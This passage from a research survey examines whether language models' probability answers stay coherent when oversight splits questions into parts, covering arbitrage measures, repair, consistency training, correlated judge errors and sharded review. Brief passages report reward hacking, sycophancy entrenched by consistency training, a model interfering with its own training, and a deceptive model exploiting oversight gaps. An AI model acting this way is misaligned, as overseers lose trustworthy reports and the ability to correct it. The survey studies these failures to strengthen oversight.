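When the questions covered two stocks, adding 16 events that involved both stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's entire average profit in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions, each with four about one stock and four about combinations of both. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the other sets, each combination belonged to a different single-stock event. Profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets. A similar comparison across two days gave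 a difference of 0.0021.

This matters for oversight because the subclaims in a decomposition have to determine the main claim, so they are more like the linked sets than like a random collection of questions. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this similarity.

The researchers did more damage by adding one of seven short, irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks raised the profit significantly, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from one that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

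A number like that could cause contradictions. Suppose the remark pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The probabilities of the four ranges, which should add up to 1, would then add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor who sold one ticket on each range would gain 0.18, or 0.045 per ticket, which is more than twenty times the model's average in the basic test. It is unknown whether the remarks worked this way.

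Useful information had mixed effects. A table of how often past returns fell in each range lowered the profit, but step-by-step instructions to count those returns and then apply judgment raised it, possibly because separate sessions apply judgment differently. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. In these experiments, all 14 questions came with the same extra text. But in oversight, one reviewer might see a design document and another a bug report, which could well make their judgments less coherent.

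Asking the same question up to five times and averaging the answers lowered the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. The model's contradictions therefore mostly persisted when the questions were repeated.

The researchers also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, whose outcomes nobody can check yet. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the average for questions about the next day. An overseer could run the same test on subquestions that never resolve.

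### A direct answer against a weighted sum

*Latent Coherence* tests a single equation, on questions with known true probabilities. The idea comes from Scientist AI, a design by the research organization LawZero for an AI system that only makes predictions. Such a system could answer a question directly, or it could consider several hidden causes and average its answers over them. The two routes agree if the answers obey the law of total probability,

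P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z),

where z stands for each possible hidden cause in turn. LawZero's training method penalizes inconsistent probabilities. The study asks how well current models satisfy the equation without such training.

In one example, news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model is given each source's past record. In one session, the model is asked for the probability that the plant will close. In other sessions, the model is asked for the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The newspaper's correct probability of being careful is 0.258, which leaves 0.742 for careless. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The weighted sum is 0.258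 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct answer to the question asked in the first session.

The *residual* is the difference between the direct answer and the weighted sum, measured in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model got every part right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, its residual would be about 0.2. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. The same difference in probability produces a larger residual near 0 or 1. For example, 1% and 2% are about as far apart in log-odds as 33% and 50%.

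The other questions involved machine faults, tables of test results and claims that hold only if several subclaims are true. Some questions gave every number, and others used only words such as "usually". Each of the seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

### Telling instability from incoherence

A residual can arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the question, or because they contradict each other however the question is worded. To separate these causes, the study asked 60 of its items in three wordings each. Suppose the residuals for one item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. They average zero, so the answers are unstable but not consistently off in one direction. If the residuals are instead 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the answers are off in the same direction in every wording, and asking again will not remove the contradiction.

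Even for a perfectly coherent model, an average of three noisy residuals will rarely be exactly zero, so the study subtracts the part that noise would produce:

persistent residual² = mean of (average residual for each item)² − σ²/3.

Here σ² is the variance of the residuals across wordings of the same item, averaged over the items. If the right-hand side is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

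GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show why this correction matters. Both had a mean residual of 0.26 and similar noise. Noise alone would give GLM's three-wording averages a typical size of 0.53/√3, or about 0.31. The actual size was about 0.33, so almost all of GLM's residual could be noise. For Gemini, noise alone would give 0.29, but the actual size was about 0.40. Averaging over several wordings should therefore reduce GLM's residual much more than Gemini's.

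| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise (σ) | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rank correlation of residual with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 | 7,200 |
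| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The mean residuals correspond to gaps of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Four models showed clear persistent incoherence, though GPT's was small. The intervals are wide because the estimates come from only 57 items. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

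Persistent incoherence varies from item to item, so an overseer can't remove it with a fixed correction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its weighted sums, and Gemini's were lower.

The residuals were close to zero on the simplest items that stated every number, which only required calculation. They were largest on claims that needed several linked subclaims to be true and came with evidence described only in words. The mean residual on these claims was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 on fault diagnoses that also used only words. The items with the largest residuals are probably the closest to decomposed oversight.

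More reasoning was not associated with more coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the units of text they generated before answering. Other differences between the models could explain this, so the study also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Answers to wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, all compatible with zero. The study observed only natural variation in reasoning length and did not test whether giving a model a larger reasoning budget changes its coherence.

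### Incoherence as a warning sign

Because the true probabilities are known, *Latent Coherence* can show that a model's contradictory answers are usually also its inaccurate ones. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62.

Part of this is arithmetic, because the residual can't exceed the sum of the errors in the direct answer and the weighted sum. If the two estimates are 0.5 apart, for example, they can't both be within 0.2 of the truth. If their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the arithmetic alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. In practice the two estimates share much of their error, so the arithmetic part is probably smaller. GPT's direct answers, for instance, were off by 0.34 on average but differed from its weighted sums by only 0.08.

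Much of the rest may come from mixing easy and hard questions. Across all the models, the direct answers had an average error of 0.09 on items that stated every number and 0.69 on items that used only words. The residuals were also generally larger on the word-only items. An overseer who can already see that a question is vague may therefore learn less from the residual than the correlation suggests. Some of the error on the word-only items also reflects how a model translates words like "usually" into numbers, and a different translation isn't necessarily a mistake.

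A large residual also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When Gemini's residual was above 0.5, the weighted sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku that figure was 28%. The weighted sum did better on one battery-testing item, where DeepSeek had to find the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.67, the rate among batteries that the technicians had charged slowly. This was too high because most of those batteries came from the production line whose batteries did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's answers about each production line were all correct, so the weighted sum gave the true value of about 0.61.

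*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* found an even sharper difference between two smaller systems that sort text into categories, Jev and Laya. For customer requests, each system either chose directly among 150 specific purposes or judged ten broad subjects first and then the purposes within each one. Compared with choosing directly, combining the two-step judgments lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Jev also lost accuracy and Laya gained it on two other datasets. On one of those, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points but its confidence became less reliable, as the average gap between its confidence and its success rate grew from 0.046 to 0.124. An overseer would need some questions with known answers to learn whether splitting decisions helps a particular model.

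Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, reached a similar conclusion about statistical models that choose which data to collect next. They compared a model's current prediction with the average prediction it expected to make after seeing new data. The two should match by the same law of total probability, with the new data in place of the hidden cause. Their measure of incoherence tracked how far decisions could go wrong, but the harm from a bad decision depended mostly on the model's accuracy. They treat incoherence as a sign of a possible problem, not as proof of one.

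### What each design can catch

The two main studies would help an overseer in different ways. Andrews and Sarkar measure guaranteed profit, which is zero only if all 14 answers fit a single distribution, so it detects any contradiction among them. *Latent Coherence* mainly tests one equation, which answers can satisfy while breaking other rules, but it has exact true probabilities and can therefore connect a particular contradiction to a particular error. Andrews and Sarkar can't do this with stock returns, because each return happens only once and a single outcome is little evidence of whether 0.4 was the right probability.

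The stock experiments suggest that an overseer who sends subquestions to separate sessions should choose a coherent model, keep stray remarks out of the prompts, and expect more contradictions when the subquestions are more closely linked. The hidden-cause experiments suggest asking the main question both directly and in parts, using a few wordings, and rechecking the answers where the direct answer still differs widely from the one derived from the parts.

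Simpler checks may miss incoherence. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, but the model still committed some conjunction fallacies. The models in *Latent Coherence* also passed such basic checks in nearly all cases.

Even the basic check can fail, depending on how the overseer obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, in two ways. They asked the model to state a number, and they measured the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.12 for the stated numbers and 0.29 for the first-word probabilities. With the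 second method, the model in effect answered "no" to both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both.

### Separate sessions or one conversation

Asking related questions together can remove most of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit, but pairing questions with a looser logical relation raised it, so the benefit seems to depend on which questions are asked together.

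Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with forecasts of political and economic events. They tested whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to 1, whether stricter versions of a claim were rated no more probable than looser ones, and whether two wordings of the same claim got the same answer. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan before September and an 88% chance of no blockade.

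When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the question sets produced a contradiction in almost every combination of three models and three kinds of test. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when the questions came one after another in the same chat. Filbry and colleagues counted any contradiction, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness, so some of the failures in separate chats may be noise.

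Sending the questions together doesn't always help. Li, He and Li asked Jev ten related questions about each text, first in separate requests and then in a single one. Both times, the probabilities of a claim and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.064. Random variation alone would have produced a gap of only about 0.013. Jev returns probabilities without writing any text, so a plausible explanation is that it doesn't use one answer when producing the next, though its design isn't public. In Filbry and colleagues' chats, by contrast, each earlier answer stayed in the model's context.

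*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't require the answers to agree. This is a fair objection to calling the model irrational for inconsistent answers, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to merge them.

However, an overseer who asks all the questions together can no longer rely on incoherence as a warning sign. A model that guesses 0.9 for the first question can make its later answers fit that guess, and they will be coherent even if the guess was bad. The students whose answers Collins and colleagues reanalysed seem to have done the same when related statements appeared together. The experiments with joint questions measured consistency, so they don't show whether the joint answers were also more accurate.

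An overseer could use separate sessions to find contradictions and a joint session to get numbers that can be merged. None of these studies tested that combination, or a model that was trying to mislead. Such a model could probably mislead more easily in a single conversation, because it could see every claim that its answers had to be consistent with.

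## Repairing or training for coherence in language models

An overseer whose separate sessions return contradictory answers can adjust the answers until they are consistent, or train the model to contradict itself less. Either method can make the answers more coherent, but in experiments so far, accuracy has usually improved only when something besides logical consistency also contributed.

### Betting against a forecaster

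*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) presents ten checks for forecasts of real events. Each check asks a model a few related questions separately and tests whether the answers follow one rule, for instance that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

They measure a violation by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but here the bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker instead of buying tickets at fixed prices. Moving a claim's price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, which should sum to 1. The bettor's best trade moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.01 whether or not the claim is true. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is also off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057 because the logarithmic rule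 weights errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites. They tested forecasters built on eight language models, all now outdated, and compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score after the events resolved.

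| Check | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

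The conditional checks seem to be good stand-ins for accuracy, perhaps partly because better models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the ten checks together were only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam. A second measure of violation, in standard deviations instead of profit, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

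### Repairing the answers

The bettor's best prices are coherent, so Paleka and colleagues used them as new forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a base model the original question and related ones that it generates, adjusts the answers to make them coherent, and returns the adjusted answer to the original. It can repeat this process with the repaired forecaster as the new base model.

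With GPT-4o mini as the base forecaster, the repairs reduced violations of the rules they used, most for negation, less for paraphrases and least for the law of total probability. Repairing for negation and paraphrases together reduced violations of both. But the repaired forecasts were not reliably better on checks the program hadn't used, or reliably more accurate.

The program can leave contradictions even on the check it uses to adjust answers. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. To answer the original question, the program adjusts the first two probabilities against each other and gets about 0.55. When asked the second question, it adjusts 0.6 against 0.7 and answers about 0.65, so the original question and its paraphrase still get different answers.

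Repeating the repair also requires many model calls, so Paleka and colleagues limited their experiments. A single negation repair needs two base forecasts, and each further level doubles the number, so four levels need 16 unless the program reuses answers. A check with four questions would need 256 at four levels. These counts follow from the procedure and leave out the calls used to generate the related questions.

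Repair did not improve accuracy, even though the theorem guarantees that it lowers the total penalty. These results are compatible because the program returns only one of the repaired answers.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found that the effect of repair depends on which answers it combines. Projecting the answers of a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, onto coherent ones raised its accuracy from 53% to 61% on claims paired with their negations. On claims asked in two different formats, accuracy fell from 50% to 47%. The model was close to guessing in both cases, so a larger model might behave differently.

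### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy also argues that more of the usual training can't remove every contradiction. Language models first learn to predict text, and the text comes from people who disagree. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. The first writes 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones, and the second writes the rest. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor who buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 gains 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

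Both predictions are reasonable, since style is evidence about the author. But an overseer who rewords a question adds no evidence about the claim. Predicting text never requires the model to compare its answers across the two styles, so Dragonevskiy concludes that only an extra term in the training objective can remove the difference between them.

### Penalties for contradiction

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit per ticket that Andrews and Sarkar measured as a training penalty. The trainer invents a small set of outcomes, such as combinations of rain and sun in two cities, and asks the model for the probabilities of events built from them. The trainer needs no correct answers, because the way the events are built determines their logical relations. A model whose answers allow no guaranteed profit would also pass any other coherence test of those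 answers. Andrews describes the penalty as an addition to other training signals, because the probabilities behind coherent answers "could be arbitrary", and reports no training experiment.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for a wider class of objectives. They define a consistency score φ for a group of answers, for example 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict, and the simplest version of their proposal is to

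maximize (the usual training objective) + λ × (the average of φ),

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Two other versions treat consistency as a strict requirement, or pull the model towards the nearest set of answers that satisfies it. The paper argues for a research programme and does not test a new method. Pres and colleagues expect that judging whether two answers conflict will often be easier than producing the right ones. That is plausible for pairs, but large sets of claims can hide contradictions that no pair reveals.

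Scientist AI, the prediction-only system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), applies the idea to hidden explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how a later version would learn. If the training text includes a newspaper report that a plant will close, one model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the report, such as "the plant will close" and "the newspaper is careful". It can also propose an order or a network that breaks their joint probability into a product of conditional probabilities. A second model, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts them according to how well the statements explain the text. The Predictor could then learn about the truth of a claim as well as how often people make it. The paper's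 argument that the Predictor would be accurate is theoretical.

In this design, coherence does not determine the answer when the condition in a conditional probability is impossible, because the calculation divides zero by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system could use this freedom to influence events, and proposes avoiding contradictory questions. This may be difficult for long conditions, because checking whether many statements can all be true is NP-complete.

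### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tested a penalty of this kind on Qwen2.5-1.5B. All the trained versions learned to answer questions about real facts. For some, training added a penalty equal to a bettor's profit from contradictions between the model's answers. The bettor compared answers to a claim and its negation, and answers to the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Some versions had an *anchor*, a squared-error penalty on claims whose truth the trainer knew.

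| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported | not reported |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, bettor and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

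Learning facts alone made the model much more accurate and slightly less coherent. The bettor removed almost all the profit from negations, but without the anchor, two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but no longer matched the truth.

With the anchor, eight of ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Those runs also used a lighter penalty and kept the best intermediate version of the model, judged partly on accuracy, so the anchor may not fully explain the result. Four further runs with the anchor and the original, heavier penalty reached 95% on chains of comparisons, which suggests the lighter penalty was not essential.

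The final version was 85% accurate on new facts, compared with 83% for the version that learned only facts. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. So the bettor made the model far more coherent with little or no loss of accuracy, but didn't clearly make it more accurate.

Coherence spread beyond the trained checks. The profit from contradictions among three comparisons, such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C", fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable spread, but they adjusted a model's answers without changing the model.

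### Labels that predict one another

The best results for accuracy come from a method that uses a different notion of coherence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train models without any human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

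To measure mutual predictability, the program hides each label in turn, computes the probability the model gives that label based on all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true. The number α sets the relative weight of mutual predictability and contradictions.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises labels one at a time, fixing any contradiction this causes. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck early. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

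| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

These results are impressive for a method that sees no labels, but logical consistency contributed little to them directly. Without the rule against contradictions, accuracy on misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the choice between replies the method almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the logical rules mainly prevent such collapses. Because the labels are either true or false, the experiments don't show what would happen to an overseer's probabilities.

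Mutual predictability can help only if the model already has the right concept. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance at picking the poem they preferred. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same limit, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the original model approximates well the process that produced the data.

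### Coherent around a false belief

Suppose a model reviews the software release and gives 0.8 to "the login module is sound", 0.7 to "the payment module is sound" and 0.4 to "both are sound". The code that the modules share is faulty, and only the third answer reflects this. Training could remove the contradiction by lowering the first two answers to 0.7 and 0.6, or by raising the third to 0.56. Either change reduces a coherence penalty to zero. If training raises the third answer, the company approves a faulty release and no longer sees the contradiction that might have prompted a second look.

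Dragonevskiy accepts this objection and notes that no logical bet can make money from a coherent believer in a flat earth. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), a predictor can pass every coherence check even if its answers are unrelated to the truth.

Overconfidence can have the same effect. In Dragonevskiy's tests, an untrained 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a median profit of only 0.0001, but it also gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. Probabilities this extreme satisfy many of the checks even without careful reasoning about any claim.

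In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) show that training a model to be consistent can strengthen bad behaviour. They trained open-weight models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied one of seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became less common in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, fell in only 25% of runs and usually got worse.

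One method trained a model's internal activations on a prompt with a misleading cue to match those on the same prompt without it. On average, this cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. The sycophantic models often misbehaved even without the cue, so their own faulty answers became the training target. A possible reason for the difference is that the sycophantic replies were already uniform, with the same pattern of agreement and praise, while the attempts at reward hacking varied widely. Training for consistency would then reinforce the sycophancy and disrupt the reward hacking.

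None of the seven methods penalizes incoherent probabilities, so applying these results to coherence penalties is an inference. The researchers also created the misbehaviour deliberately. On Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base model but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version.

Methods that search for coherent labels can also find labels that track the wrong property. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several of these methods, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On the task of judging whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels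 that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

### Anchors and independent checks

The most common reply is to combine coherence with verified answers. Dragonevskiy's anchor does this. Pres and colleagues likewise recommend training for consistency together with ordinary objectives, because a model could otherwise avoid contradiction by giving empty, cautious answers. In the release example, an anchor might be past releases with known faults. If modules with hasty changes to shared code usually failed, the squared-error penalty would push the first two answers down instead of the third one up.

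An anchor works directly only on claims that people can verify, and they often can't verify the hard subquestions in oversight. Canavan and colleagues tested how far easy answers can help with harder ones. They trained a detector on simple comparisons of size and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. The other methods reached at most 75% when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the detector reached only 67%. Across all the tests, combining easy labels with coherence methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

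*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a different reply, arguing that if the Predictor gave a statement a hidden meaning, it would need a more complicated account to make that meaning fit every context. Training would penalize the extra complexity unless it improved predictions. This may discourage hidden meanings, but it doesn't protect against a false belief that explains the available text as simply as the truth does.

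A model may also learn to satisfy particular checks without becoming coherent in general. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an opponent that keeps generating checks the model is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version in which a small network chose among eight bets, four of them based on false logical relations. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the other four, up from about half, and the model became about as coherent as it did with the exact bettor. But such an opponent finds only contradictions, so it cannot detect false judgments that are consistent with each other.

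An overseer could train on some checks and reserve others as a warning sign. How well this works depends on how far the effects of training spread to the reserved checks. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training also affected comparisons the bettor had never used, so a low score on a reserved check might also be partly due to training. Neither Dragonevskiy nor Paleka and colleagues measured whether the contradictions that remain after training or repair still indicate wrong answers.

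An overseer could instead train for accuracy and use coherence only as a test. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real events correctly. The model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell. Because it was not rewarded for passing those checks, a contradiction would still be independent evidence of a problem. This approach requires questions whose answers become known, so an overseer would have to hope that what the model learns from them carries over to subquestions whose answers never do.

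## Tests of oversight by parts

An overseer can collect coherent probabilities for every part of a report and still not know how likely the whole report is to be right. Suppose an AI system's report is right only if twenty subclaims are all true, and a careful reviewer gives each one a probability of 0.95. The probability that all twenty are true can then be anything from 0 to 0.95. It is 0 if no two subclaims are ever false together, because their 5% chances of being false add up to 100%, so exactly one is always false. It is 0.95 if the subclaims are always either all true or all false. If they are independent, it is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If a shared flaw makes all twenty false 4% of the time and they otherwise fail independently, it is about 0.78.

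All these values are coherent with the reviewer's answers, so repairing incoherence gives no basis for choosing between them. An overseer who requires a probability of at least 0.5 will approve or reject the report based on an assumption about dependence that nobody asked the reviewer about.

### Shared errors and the case for splitting

Dependence can make a conclusion more or less likely than it would be if the errors were independent. When a conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, faults that tend to occur together make it more likely to hold. When several results support the same conclusion, dependence makes their combined support weaker than it looks, as with the ten safety papers that rest on one unproven assumption.

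Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of shared error when AI agents do much of the research on a new model's safety: the agents have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the papers use the same assumptions and methods. An overseer can spot some links between papers, such as a shared technique, but a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two do. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable. Relying on a few key papers would make the results easier to combine, but the overseer would have to trust whoever picked them.

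Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition useful even though some subtasks remain matters of judgment, as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole question. They leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

The subtasks may have to be much easier to judge than the whole question. Suppose a judge of the whole question is right 80% of the time, and a wrong answer to any of twenty subtasks spoils the merged verdict. If mistakes are independent, each subtask judge must be right about 98.9% of the time just to match the single judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar trade-off, in which each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true one another chance to fail. It also cites experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, who showed each human judge only one step of an argument. The judges could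 flag some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

An overseer might try to reduce such mistakes by asking several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, most of them now outdated, from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

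To measure dependence, Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the average correlation φ between the models' errors. A panel of k judges is then worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. This is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

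The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected with independent errors. Kohli found that some items being hard for every model explained only 7% of the shortfall in the main analysis. Across all the datasets, better rules for merging the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

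Other panels also provided fewer independent votes than they had judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, estimates that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helps more than adding a new prompt.

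These panels put the same question to several judges, whereas in decomposed oversight one judge often answers many questions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines a closer case, in which a single verifier grades groups of answers to the same problem. The verifier's mistakes clustered within groups. Adding more verifiers would not remove this clustering, though part of it may come from some problems being harder than others.

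### Splitting a long checklist

The clearest evidence for splitting comes from Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They asked a model to decide whether a piece of work met each item on a long list of criteria. In one arm, the model judged the whole list in a single call. In another, it did so with a much larger reasoning budget. In the *sharded* arm, separate calls each judged a small group of criteria, and every call included the whole work. The sharded calls together had the same budget as the single call with the larger budget.

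The table shows agreement with human experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Work under review | Judge | One call | One call, larger budget | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replication of AI research, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal work on long contracts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trial reports, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

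A larger budget barely helped the single call, so the difficulty seems to be the number of verdicts the model has to give at once. On the research replication, a sharded Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.75) also did better than the stronger Opus 4.6 judging everything in one ordinary call (0.68), though Opus caught up with the larger budget. The legal result is less secure because it comes from thirteen tasks, and the advantage over the single call with the larger budget could be as small as 0.002.

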